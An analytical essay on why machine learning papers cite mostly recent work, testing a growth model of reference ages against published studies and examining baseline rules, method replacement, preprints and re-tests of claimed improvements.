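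The same pattern appears within narrow topics. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* reports that 62% of the citations in its sample of 2025 papers on reward models were to work less than two years old. If the ages of the cited works followed an exponential distribution with the same share under two years, their mean would be 2.1 years, but the actual mean was 3.6.

### Steady growth gives a steady age

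In the model, the mean age of references depends on the field's growth rate, not its size. If output grows by the same percentage each year, each year's papers outnumber the previous year's by the same factor, so the mix of ages stays the same however large the field becomes. References get younger only if growth speeds up or authors drop older work faster.

New literatures are an exception. Egghe showed in 2010, as Traag recounts, that the mean age of references rises for a while even when growth is steady and authors cite at random, because at first there are no old papers to cite. With 5% growth and *k* = 0, the mean age is 8.4 years when the literature is 20 years old, and 13.7 years when it is 40. This effect makes references older, so it can't explain a fall in their mean age.

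A small acceleration in growth would have been enough to explain why the mean age of references in machine learning fell from 10.9 years to 7.6. That fall requires *g* + *k* to rise from 0.09 to 0.13. Growth accelerated far more than this, so the timing of the acceleration is a useful test. The last column below applies *k* = 0.07 to the actual submissions in each year. It assumes growth of about 2% a year before 2013, so that the model starts at the observed age.

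| Year | Growth in submissions | Observed mean age | Mean age in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 2014 | 6% | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| 2015 | 52% | 9.3 | 10.4 |
| 2016 | 36% | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| 2017 | 54% | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 2018 | 102% | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2019 | 87% | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| 2020 | 26% | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 2021 | 18% | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| 2022 | 5% | 7.6 | 3.3 |

The model predicts the wrong timing for the fall, as well as the wrong size. Three-quarters of the observed fall had happened by 2017, compared with about a third of the fall in the model. Submissions then nearly quadrupled in two years, but the observed mean age fell by only 0.6 years. The early figures are rough because they come from a few hundred papers a year. Still, authors seem to have been dropping older work from their references faster between 2013 and 2017, for reasons other than the number of new papers.

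Nguyen and Eger interpret the levelling off from 2020 to 2022 as the end of an exponential decay, with the age of references approaching a floor. The growth model has no permanent floor. If growth had stayed at 5%, the mean age would have started rising back towards 8.3 years once the papers from the boom had aged. Because that rise would have been delayed, both interpretations fit the data up to 2022.

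Growth has since risen, at least at conferences. NeurIPS submissions rose 42% in 2026 alone, so the model predicts that references have become younger again. Even before then, the plateau wasn't universal. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the median citation age in industry-funded AI papers kept falling from 2018 to 2022.

### The dispute over volume

Nguyen and Eger attribute the younger references to the "dynamics" of AI research and object to calling them a bias. Their comparison across fields supports a link with growth. Submissions rose 32-fold in language processing, 22-fold in computer vision, 20-fold in machine learning and 6-fold in cryptography and security. The mean age of references fell in the same order, most in language processing (44%) and least in cryptography and security (22%).

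References in statistical methodology got 11% older even though the field's submissions rose 3.6-fold. This is consistent with the model, which predicts older references when growth slows, because the field's growth slowed from about 18% a year before 2017 to 11% a year afterwards.

This explanation doesn't separate the two rates in the model. Nguyen and Eger use "dynamics" to mean both that many new researchers and papers are arriving, which is *g*, and that the best methods change quickly, which is *k*. A successful new method can raise both rates by attracting researchers and making older papers less useful. The correlation across fields therefore can't show which rate made references younger.

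Wahle and colleagues reply that references got younger even after adjusting for the number of papers. Their volume-adjusted citation age is

mean citation age / log(*V* + 1)

where *V* is the number of papers in the field that year. In language processing this measure fell by 10.4% from its peak, compared with 12.8% without the adjustment. They conclude that growth in volume doesn't directly drive the trend.

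The adjustment can't support that conclusion, because it uses the size of the field instead of its growth rate. If a field's output grows steadily from 1,000 to 20,000 papers a year while the mean age of its references stays at 2.5 years, the logarithm of its output rises from 6.9 to 9.9 and the adjusted age falls by 30%.

The adjustment also moves the figure in the wrong direction. Dividing by a rising number makes a fall steeper, so if the number of papers was growing, the adjusted fall should have been larger than 12.8%. It could be smaller only if the number of papers had shrunk, perhaps because the database was missing some recent ones, or if the two percentages measure different things. The second explanation seems quite possible, since Wahle and colleagues first give 12.8% as the decline in the share of citations more than ten years old, and later as the decline in mean age.

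They also report that volume and citation age are only weakly correlated, at 0.19 for language processing since 1980. That is only weak evidence against the growth explanation, because under steady growth volume would rise while citation age stayed the same, which would also give a correlation near zero. The correlations by decade are more informative. In language processing, the correlation was 0.65 in 2000–2010 and −0.47 in 2010–2020. Higher volume coincided with older references in the first decade and younger references in the second, so the number of papers can't be the whole explanation. The growth rate or authors' habits must have changed too.

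A better adjustment would divide the number of references to each year's papers by the number of papers published that year. In the simple model, this removes *g* and leaves *k*. If *k* rose after 2013, authors did start dropping older work faster. Neither side made this calculation for machine learning, but researchers have made similar corrections for other parts of science.

### References got older for much of the last century

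*Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature* (Larivière, Archambault and Gingras, 2007) tracked references from 1900 to 2004. The two world wars come close to an experiment on the effect of growth. Scientists published fewer papers in those years, and the age of the work they cited jumped because they had to rely on papers from before the war.

After 1945 the literature grew quickly, and the mean age of references fell until about 1975. Then growth slowed and references got older. In natural science and engineering, the median age rose from about 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004, while in medicine it rose only to 5.5. Larivière and colleagues call the changes a "mechanical reflection" of the literature's growth rate. In the model, slower growth also makes references older. With *k* = 0.07, a drop in growth from 5% to 3% raises their mean age from 8.3 years to 10.

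In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Verstak, Acharya and colleagues at Google (2014) found that 36% of citations in 2013 went to work at least ten years old, a share 28% higher than in 1990. In computer science, the share rose by 39%. The number of papers published each year nearly tripled over the same period, which by itself should have kept references young. The researchers attribute the shift towards older work to online search and digitised archives, which made an old paper about as easy to find as a new one.

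We can use the model to estimate how large that effect would have to be. If reference ages are exponentially distributed, the share of references at least ten years old is e^(−10(*g* + *k*)), so *g* + *k* fell from 0.127 to 0.102. A tripling in 23 years is growth of about 4.8% a year, so *g* is about 0.048. If that rate was steady, *k* fell from 0.079 to 0.054, and the time it took for interest in a given paper to halve rose from about 9 years to about 13.

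Researchers disagree about whether searching online leads authors to older work. James Evans concluded in 2008 that authors cited newer papers as more journals went online, perhaps because searching replaced browsing. Verstak and colleagues found no sign of this. Pan, Petersen and colleagues tested the idea in *The Memory of Science* (2016), using a simulation where authors find some references by following other papers' reference lists. Raising the share of references found this way from one in five to two in five shifted citations from the newest papers towards those roughly 8 to 45 years old.

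A better objection, from Davis and Cochran, is that references have been getting older since the 1960s, long before online search existed. They suggest that funders may have moved towards incremental and applied research, whose authors need to cite ageing foundational papers. On The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Davis added that the photocopier, the fax machine and email might have contributed as much as Google. A member of the Google team replied that the trend had sped up as archives went online. The first third of the increase since 1990 took 12 years, the next third took 7 and the last took 4. Search therefore can't have started the trend, but it may well have strengthened it.

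How much search explains beyond the effect of growth depends on whether science's growth really slowed. Larivière and colleagues saw a slowdown after 1980 in one commercial database, while Verstak and colleagues saw output triple in Google's index. *Back to the past* (2016) questions whether there was a slowdown and considers other explanations. Databases grow when they cover more journals as well as when more research is published, so neither count is a clean measure of *g*.

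### Ageing by the calendar or by the number of newer papers

The simple model assumes that papers lose readers at a fixed rate per year. They might instead lose readers to newer papers. In that case, even steady growth would make papers lose readers faster and faster, because each year would bring more new papers than the last.

Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Attention decay in science*, found evidence for this in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics. For highly cited papers, they measured the time from the year each paper got the most citations to the last year it still got at least half as many. That time became shorter over the decades, but it stayed roughly constant when measured by the number of papers the discipline published in the meantime.

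The result depends on the definition. When Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues used the *first* year in which citations fell below half their peak, the number of intervening papers rose over time.

In *Publication Boost in Web of Science Journals*, Šubelj and Fiala also looked forward in time, using about 490,000 computer science articles and 1.8 million physics articles. Computer science seemed to have an unusual and changing citation pattern, but most of the difference from physics disappeared when they divided each year's citations by the number of articles published that year. They concluded that citing habits had not changed. Their data stop in 2014 and leave out conference papers, so they miss most of machine learning and nearly all of the period when its references became younger.

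Nguyen and Eger apply the idea of competition when they say that 2022 can count as "5 years" from the viewpoint of 2013, because ACL submissions rose fivefold. Taken literally, this would have cut the mean age of references in language processing from 10.9 years to 2.2, but it only fell to 6.15. The model by Pan and colleagues predicts an even stronger effect. It sets *k* at five times the growth rate, which works reasonably well for science as a whole, where the number of papers grew by 3.3% a year. At machine learning's 33%, the references that authors find directly would have a mean age of six months.

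Counting all the papers in a field probably exaggerates the competition each paper faces. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues note that researchers mostly follow the literature on their own topic, though that literature is hard to separate from the rest. If machine learning grew twentyfold largely by adding new topics, the literature on each topic grew much less, so each paper gained far fewer competitors than the field's total growth suggests.

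## Why do machine learning researchers build mainly on recent work?

Between 2013 and 2017, machine learning researchers began dropping older work from their citations faster. The growing number of papers doesn't explain this change, but several habits and pressures in the field might. Some make researchers depend on recent work, meaning they would have built something else or run different experiments without it. Others only change which papers researchers cite. The average age of citations reflects both, but only the first kind is evidence that the field builds on recent work.

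### Comparisons with the best current result

A typical machine learning paper proposes a method and reports its scores in a table alongside those of rival methods, called baselines. Beating the best classifier from 2019 proves little if several later ones have also beaten it, so researchers have to compare a new classifier with the current best method and cite that method. Mathematicians rarely need such a comparison, because a theorem is new if nobody has proved it before, and theorems proved in 1950 are still true.

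If the need to compare against recent work is a major cause, papers should gain recent references without losing old ones, because authors add these comparisons to what they would have cited anyway. Bollmann and Elliott found roughly this pattern in natural language processing, where the number of old references per paper held steady and the number of very recent ones grew.

Conference reviewers routinely compare a paper with earlier work. ICML tells them that judgments of originality and significance often depend on this comparison. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main language-processing conferences, gives "The paper is missing recent baselines" as an example of a vague complaint, and asks reviewers to name the missing methods instead.

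Conferences also need a rule for "contemporaneous" work, which came out too late for authors to be held responsible for it. NeurIPS (2026), ICLR and ACL Rolling Review have different rules.

| Venue | Work too recent to count against a submission | Work available only as a preprint |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Online after 1 March 2026 | Same rule as for published papers |
| ICLR 2026 | Published on or after 24 July 2025, two months before the deadline | Authors never have to compare with it |
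| ACL Rolling Review | Published less than three months before the deadline | Leaving it out doesn't count as a weakness |

The rules excuse authors from some comparisons with recent work, but still largely expect them to cite it. NeurIPS expects authors to cite and discuss contemporaneous work, and to run comparisons where feasible. It treats any paper that influenced the submission as prior work, whatever its date. ICLR strongly encourages authors to cite recent preprints they know of. ICML asks reviewers to consider whether a missing paper would change the conclusions, and says that some omissions are minor.

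ICLR can require authors to compare their work with a peer-reviewed paper two months after that paper appears. A rejected paper that goes to another conference generally faces a later cut-off for these comparisons, so its authors may have to add newer baselines. ACL Rolling Review avoids this by keeping the cut-off from the original submission.

ICLR also tells reviewers that failing to achieve the best result is not in itself a reason to reject a paper. ACL Rolling Review's list of common reviewing problems, collected over past conferences, includes the complaint that a paper's results aren't the best, so at least some reviewers were making it. The guidelines don't show how often they did, or how many references authors add to prevent the complaint.

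Researchers depend on recent work to some extent, because they can't show that a new method is an improvement without comparing it to a recent rival method. But they may have come up with the new method without reading the paper on the rival one.

### When a better method replaces a whole family

Vision researchers once designed by hand the features a program looked for in a photograph, such as edges and corners, and trained a fairly simple classifier on those features. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, learned its features from the pixels and did much better. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that many vision techniques from before AlexNet now have almost no influence.

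Hendrycks and Woodside's other main example is BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. Before BERT, researchers mostly designed a separate system for each language task, such as answering questions or judging whether a review was positive. BERT learned from a large body of general text, and researchers could then adapt the same model to many tasks with a little extra training. Hendrycks and Woodside consider nearly all earlier language techniques irrelevant.

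That seems too strong if it includes ideas as well as finished systems. BERT is a transformer, a design from 2017. ELMo, another language model trained on general text, came out a few months before BERT. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ELMo paper second in citations, behind BERT's, among papers from the main language-processing conferences.

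If new methods replace old ones, the ages of references should change in a specific way. Suppose the ages of a field's references are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 years. Then a new method arrives, and authors stop citing older papers about methods. Half of their references are about other things, such as datasets and mathematics, and don't change.

| Years since the replacement | Mean age of references about methods | Mean age of all references |
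|---|---|---|
| Before it | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 7.1 |

If one new method completely replaces an old one, the papers researchers cite should therefore become much newer at once, then slowly get older again as literature on the new method builds up.

In Nguyen and Eger's arXiv data, the mean age of citations in language processing fell gradually, with about two-thirds of the drop happening by 2016 and 87% by 2018. BERT only appeared in October 2018, so it can't have caused most of the drop. The timing better fits the arrival of neural networks, which Nguyen and Eger date to around 2014, after word2vec, a method that learns from text to represent each word as a list of numbers. In vision, 95% of the drop had happened by 2018, but the series starts in 2013, so it can't show how old vision references were before AlexNet.

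A gradual fall makes sense if researchers switched over several years and further replacements followed the first. There is only a slight sign of the predicted recovery. The median age rose from 3 years in 2019 to 4 in 2021 in vision, but stayed at 3 in language processing.

Comparing fields gives better evidence than the shape of the curve. Researchers in algorithms and data structures are also computer scientists who publish at conferences and post preprints, but deep learning replaced far less of their work. Over the same decade, they shifted towards citing slightly older work.

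Nguyen and Eger describe a smaller case, the automatic scoring of machine-written text. For many years, researchers relied on BLEU and ROUGE, two methods from the early 2000s that count the words and phrases a machine's text shares with a person's. From the late 2010s, much better methods based on neural networks quickly took over. Researchers were willing to cite a fifteen-year-old method while nothing better existed, which suggests they weren't simply chasing novelty.

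So method replacement probably explains more of the decline in the 2010s than any other cause, and it reflects real dependence on newer work. It explains less convincingly why references are still young, because the transformer has been the main design for language models since 2017. Developers do replace individual trained models, often within months.

### Preprints and the conference calendar

Suppose a team needs four months to build on a result after reading about it. If each team first waited eight months for the previous result to appear at a conference, a chain of follow-up papers would advance one step a year. With preprints, the chain can advance three steps a year, so a paper from three years ago may be nine steps behind.

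Conferences are also fairly quick. ICLR scheduled decisions for its 2027 conference 12 weeks after the submission deadline, and researchers don't have to wait that long to read or cite a paper. Authors may post their papers on arXiv during review, and the reviewing site provides a reference, without author names, for citing papers still under review.

This should produce many references that are only a year or two old, and in the 49,811 conference papers covered by *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, the most common age of a cited work was two years. New papers should also collect citations faster. Li and colleagues tested this with 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, counting the days each paper in the most-cited fifth took to reach 100 citations. Between 2010 and 2019, the average fell from about 1,100 days to 800 across all the subfields,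 and from 1,100 to 400 in computer vision.

Li and colleagues suggest that preprints and shared code helped results spread faster, and that vision gained most because researchers can test new methods quickly on standard benchmarks. Those explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them, and growth in the number of papers could produce the same result. Reaching 100 citations in 400 days instead of 1,100 means collecting them 2.75 times as fast. Yearly vision preprints rose from 662 in 2013 to 8,489 in 2019, nearly thirteenfold. With that many more papers citing earlier work, a leading paper would reach 100 citations faster even if nobody read new work any sooner.

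Measured speed may also depend on when the count of days begins. Li and colleagues note that AI papers often receive citations before their formal publication. If the count begins at formal publication, a paper that has been on arXiv for six months already has some of its 100 citations on the first day. Measured speed would then rise as more authors posted preprints, even if citations came no faster after the first posting.

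Physics is the main reason to doubt that preprints alone keep references recent. arXiv began in 1991 as a server for particle physicists, who used it heavily long before machine learning researchers did. Yet the age of references in particle phenomenology papers rose by more than three years between 2013 and 2022. Preprints let researchers build on very recent results, but researchers only do so if those results make older ones less useful.

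### Starting from someone else's model

Training a large model from scratch costs far more than most research groups can afford, so they download a trained model, adapt it with some additional training, and run their experiments on the result. Unlike mathematicians, who can build on an old theorem as easily as a new one, they usually choose the latest release, because it performs better and because reviewers may doubt that a finding about an old model still holds.

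The most-cited papers show how much researchers rely on shared models and software. In Li and colleagues' data, four of the top five papers from language-processing conferences introduced downloadable models, including BERT and ELMo. The fifth introduced Transformers, a software library for running such models. In machine learning, the third most-cited paper describes PyTorch, Meta's library for building and training neural networks. The database undercounts citations when a paper exists in several versions, so the exact order may be wrong.

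Reuse doesn't always make references more recent. A 2026 paper that cites PyTorch is citing a seven-year-old paper, and the ImageNet paper dates from 2009. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that datasets tend to outlast methods. If reuse is keeping references recent, it must be because of trained models, which researchers replace much more often than datasets or programming libraries.

Sometimes authors have to use newer work. NeurIPS tells them not to use datasets that the creators have withdrawn or declared obsolete, except to audit or criticise them. ACL Rolling Review, by contrast, warns reviewers against routinely demanding comparisons with companies' closed models. It attributes this demand to the assumption that researchers can only study scientific questions on the best systems.

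Experiments that start from a downloaded model are the clearest case of real dependence on recent work, because they can't run without the model. But some of the borrowed work is older than the date on the reference. A project that starts from a 2025 language model also uses the transformer from 2017 and a training procedure from the 1980s, whether or not the paper cites them.

### Ideas that nobody cites anymore

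Nearly every neural network is trained with backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and therefore how to adjust it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in a 1986 paper. An author today can just write that they trained the model, because readers know what that involves.

When an idea becomes so widely known that people stop citing its source, the sociologist Robert Merton called it "obliteration by incorporation." Software probably speeds this up in machine learning. PyTorch runs backpropagation with a single command, so a researcher can use the method for years without reading the 1986 paper that popularized it. Researchers can then cite PyTorch instead of the papers behind the methods it contains.

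Leaving out a few classic works can greatly lower the mean age of a paper's references. Suppose a 2026 paper has 50 references with a mean age of 6 years, so their ages add up to 300. If the list also included the sources of four ideas used in the paper: backpropagation (1986), convolutional networks (1989), stochastic gradient methods (1951) and Claude Shannon's information theory (1948), those works would be 40, 37, 75 and 78 years old. They would add 230 years to the total and raise the mean to 530/54, or 9.8 years.

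Uncited classics can make the mean age of a field's references misleadingly low, but they would barely change the median. In machine learning, the median age fell too, from 7 years to 4 between 2013 and 2022, so uncited classics can't be the main reason that the field's references became younger.

Uncited ideas also don't obviously set machine learning apart, since physicists use calculus without citing Newton. They could explain the gap between fields only if machine learning researchers stopped citing standard ideas sooner than other scientists do, and some famous examples are evidence against that. The transformer paper is still the most-cited paper in Li and colleagues' data by a wide margin, and citations to the 1997 LSTM paper rose in the 2010s as neural networks spread through language processing.

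Researchers depend on backpropagation as much as they ever did, even when their papers don't cite its source. Reference lists alone can't show how often papers use an older idea without citing it. A direct test would compare the number of papers that use an idea with the number that cite its source.

### Newcomers, company money and search tools

Machine learning has many newcomers, who may know the field's recent papers better than its history. ICLR reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on its list of reviewers, and that much of the recent rise in submissions across machine learning conferences comes from papers whose authors aren't qualified to review. ICLR now lets each author submit only one such paper. Its organisers also say that better AI tools are bringing more people into research.

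The effect on the age of references is probably small. If the papers in that 20% cited work a year younger than the work other papers cite, the mean age would fall by 0.2 years. Newcomers may not cite younger work at all. In five other fields, including robotics, Milojević found that senior researchers cited current work about as much as junior ones did.

Industry funding has a small measured effect too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* compared papers from 2018 to 2022 by the funders thanked in each paper. The mean citation age was 4.79 years for industry-funded papers, 4.92 for papers with other funding and 5.03 for unfunded papers. The largest gap is about three months. Only a tenth of the papers had industry funding, so removing their extra bias towards recent work would raise the overall mean by less than a week.

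Even that gap of 0.25 years may come from the choice of topic. Ten fields, mostly within computer science, received 77% of the citations in industry-funded papers and 72% of those in unfunded papers. If the cited work from other fields is five years older on average, this difference of five percentage points accounts for the entire gap.

However, some company involvement doesn't appear in acknowledgements. Comparing papers by funding also leaves out companies' influence on researchers they don't fund, who still use PyTorch and download companies' models. Companies probably affect the age of references much more through what they release than through the papers they fund.

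Search tools could push citations towards either old or new work. Most evidence from before chatbots suggests that online search made old papers easier to find. An AI model that suggests references from memory can't include papers published after its training data ends, so it might favour older, famous ones. A model that searches the web can find preprints from the past week.

AI tools can't explain how machine learning came to cite such recent work, because nearly all of the decline in the age of its references happened before 2020, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The tools may be changing citations now. Chen and colleagues found a link between younger references and signs of AI-assisted writing, but researchers who use AI to write an abstract don't necessarily use it to choose references.

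### Are the recent references the important ones?

Reference lists have become so long that the average age of a paper's references may be a poor guide to the age of the work it builds on. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that the average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987 and 61 in 2022. The number then fell to 56 in 2023 and 55 in 2024, and nobody has established why. Authors lose almost nothing by adding a reference, since neither NeurIPS nor ICLR counts the reference list towards the page limit, but leaving out a recent paper may annoy a reviewer.

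Nguyen and Eger found that the citations Semantic Scholar labels "highly influential" were on average 0.8 years younger than citations in general. In computer vision in 2022, the influential ones had a mean age of 5.1 years, compared with 5.9 for all citations. This is decent evidence that authors don't add recent papers mainly for show, because if they did, the references that mattered most to them should be older than the rest.

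Semantic Scholar's measure doesn't fully separate the papers that authors built on from the ones they had to beat, because it mainly counts mentions. A rival method can appear in the introduction, the experiments and every results table, while the source of an essential idea can get one mention or none. The 0.8-year difference is also an average over all 15 fields in the study, so it can't explain why machine learning's references are younger than those of physics or mathematics.

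Rangarajan and Krishnan propose that every NeurIPS paper name its three core citations, the ones readers need to understand the paper and evaluate its contribution. Their aim is to improve the writing, but this would also give a much better measure of how recent the work is that papers build on. Three references are only about 5% of a typical NeurIPS list, so their ages could differ a great deal from the published averages.

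## Does a quick turnover of papers show that a field is advancing?

When papers cite mostly recent work, newer papers are displacing older ones in reference lists. Inferring fast progress from this turnover requires three premises.

1. Authors cite the work they use.
2. They stop using a piece of work when something better replaces it.
3. Frequent replacement adds up to fast progress.

The first premise is only roughly true of machine learning, where authors also cite rivals they need to beat and don't cite ideas that everybody knows. The third fails even if the other two hold, because progress depends on how much better each replacement is as well as how often one arrives. Suppose two fields each replace their best method once a year, and authors cite only the current one. Each new method is 5% better than the last in the first field and 50% better in the second. After ten years, the best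 method is about 1.6 times as good as the original in the first field and about 58 times as good in the second, but the papers cited in both fields have been equally recent throughout.

### Comparisons across fields

In the pooled data from Wahle and colleagues, medicine and engineering cite work about as young as machine learning's. If the age of references measured progress, medicine would have advanced slightly faster than machine learning between 1980 and 2023. No common scale exists for checking that, but it's hard to think of anything in medicine that doubles every few months. Wahle and colleagues point out that doctors have replaced many treatments over time, which is consistent with younger references indicating progress. They also suggest that because many medical journals limit the number of references, authors may keep the recent studies and drop the foundational ones. Medicine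 is a fairly mild counterexample, since the pooled figures include decades in which machine learning's references weren't unusually young either.

Computing in the 2000s advanced quickly without a quick turnover of papers. From 2003 to 2007 its references were of ordinary age, while the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. One could object that chipmakers produced those gains and most computing papers were about something else. But the same objection applies to machine learning now, because a few companies with very large training budgets build the frontier models, while other people write most of the tens of thousands of papers whose references are counted. A company can improve its next model by training it with four times the compute, without any change in what those papers cite.

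### Abandoning methods that nobody has beaten

The second premise is that authors drop a method because a better one has arrived. Researchers can test this by running old and new methods under the same conditions, and the new ones have often been no better.

Recommender systems predict which products, films or articles a person will like. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 papers published at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, each proposing a new deep-learning method. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They then tuned several simple methods on the same data, such as recommending whatever similar users had chosen. These often beat six of the seven deep-learning methods. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not beat a well-tuned linear model.

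In one experiment, the researchers hid an item that each person had chosen and counted how often a system listed it among five suggestions. On data from the review site Epinions, a neural method from 2018 succeeded 42% of the time, while suggesting the five most popular items to everybody succeeded 54% of the time. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones, and described "a certain level of stagnation."

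Part of the explanation is that researchers tend to compare a new method with recent ones of the same kind. If the first neural method never beat the older techniques, a second one can beat the first and still be no better than those techniques. Each such comparison adds a recent reference and looks like a step forward. Deep learning didn't create the problem, since a 2009 analysis of document search had already concluded that reported improvements "don't add up."

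Metric learning had a similar problem, though its papers did keep citing the old methods. Researchers in this field train a network to place pictures of similar things close together, which is useful for image search and face recognition. Many papers reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 13 training rules, plus one combined with a way of selecting training examples. It used the same network and tuning procedure for all of them and averaged ten training runs.

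The table gives the share of test photographs whose closest match showed the same kind of bird, the same model of car or the same product.

| Photographs | Before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best rule from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The old rule did best on birds. On cars, the best newer rule made about a fifth fewer errors, but that gain took 12 years. In comparison, winners of the ImageNet contest cut errors by about 30% every year.

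Musgrave and colleagues trace some of the exaggeration to a 2016 paper that implemented the old rules badly. Most later authors copied its low scores instead of running the old rules themselves. They cited work they hadn't used, so the first premise is false here, as well as the second.

Some of the published improvement may still have been real but had a different cause. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a newer network than its competitors did. On the bird photographs, that network scored 49% before any metric learning, compared with 41% for the older one. Musgrave and colleagues held the network fixed, so their results exclude this kind of gain. Metric learning was improving partly because researchers adopted newer networks from image classification, but they credited their own training rules.

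### Re-tests of language-model methods

Researchers have proposed many improvements to the transformer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 of them in one codebase, on a model with about 220 million parameters. Most didn't meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that helped were either minor changes or had been developed in the codebase used for the tests, which suggests that some gains depend on details of the original software.

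That model was small, and researchers have proposed many more changes since. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer modifications and models of one to three billion parameters. It also measured how much results vary between identical training runs. The original measure, how well a model predicts text, doesn't reliably indicate how well it does on tasks, so the paper also scored the models on 12 tasks. The 2021 conclusion held at 1.2 billion parameters.

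Optimizers, the rules that turn errors into parameter changes, are a more disputed case. Papers on new optimizers often report training language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately at four model sizes. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speed-up fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A speed-up of 1.1 times reduces the training text needed to reach a given loss by 9%, compared with 50% for a speed-up of 2 times.

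Wen and colleagues also found that many papers had compared their optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. For a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. An author could therefore report a twofold speedup from a new optimizer when adjusting AdamW's learning rate would have given the same speedup.

But re-tests can be unfair to new methods. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the best settings change with model size, and that the newer optimizers lose much of their advantage if researchers don't adjust for this. With suitable settings, three of them stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW in models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. So the newer optimizers are probably between 1.1 and 1.4 times as fast at that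 size. That improvement is worth having when a training run costs millions of dollars, but it's well short of being twice as fast.

For reasoning models, much of the trouble was noise in the scores. In early 2025, many groups further trained small open models with reinforcement learning and reported better scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American school students. The test has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the random seed, which determines the chance choices a model makes as it writes, could move a score by up to 15 points.

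They ran each model with ten seeds and averaged the results. Three Open-RS models, for which large gains had been reported, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. Most other variants of that model also showed no significant gain, but DeepScaleR improved from 28.7% to 37.0% and kept its lead on the 2025 contest.

Training models on worked solutions written by stronger models did much better in the same re-test, and the gains held up. On the 2025 contest, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.3%, one version trained this way scored 26.0%, and a later one scored 41.0%. Anyone who read the papers as they came out would have found the two approaches about equally exciting, and the papers' references would have been about equally recent.

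Weak comparisons persist in 2026. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) measures an improvement in image classifiers both against an old model's stored score and against the same model retrained from scratch. Only about a fifth of the apparent gain remained after retraining. In the cases that had looked most promising, a gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9 because the stored scores were far too low. The experiment is narrow and its fit is loose, but the mechanism is general. Researchers who look for the largest gain over a list of past results will tend to pick old scores that are too low.

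Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, checked 36 applications of deep learning in the physical and life sciences, all published in leading journals since 2024. They asked an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to write a reasonable rival method for each, and measured how much of the published gain it recovered:

(rival's score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

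The trivial score is what a constant guess or a fixed rule achieves. If guessing gets 50%, the published method 90% and the rival 88%, the rival has recovered 38 of the 40 points gained, or 95%. The median across the 36 studies was 95.5%. The rival matched or beat the published method in 12 studies and recovered less than half of the gain in six. Some rivals were neural networks, so they weren't always very simple, but none could use pretrained models or run for more than 30 minutes.

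This result counts against the new methods in those papers, but hardly against progress in AI. A model that can read a description of a scientific problem and write a competitive method for it is a good example of such progress.

These re-tests don't undermine the benchmark and time-horizon gains of frontier models, which testers measured on finished models rather than by adding up the claims in papers. The re-tests do show that a literature can turn over quickly while most of its new methods contribute little. This fits the finding that a few innovations account for most of the efficiency gains in language models. Of all the papers that determine the average age of references, progress may depend on only a handful.

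### Can a field grow too large to advance?

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that a large volume of new papers can slow a field's progress in two ways. First, readers and reviewers who can't keep up judge each paper by how it relates to famous work, so authors stay close to that work, and unfamiliar ideas are less likely to be published, read or cited. Second, an idea normally spreads as a few people notice it and tell others, but when too many new ideas arrive at once, each loses attention to newer ones before it can spread far.

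They tested this on 90 million papers from 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. In a field with 100,000 papers a year the correlation was 0.74, so the list of classics had nearly frozen. The share of new papers that counted as disruptive fell from 49% to 13%. (A paper is disruptive on this measure if the later papers that cite it mostly don't cite its own sources.)

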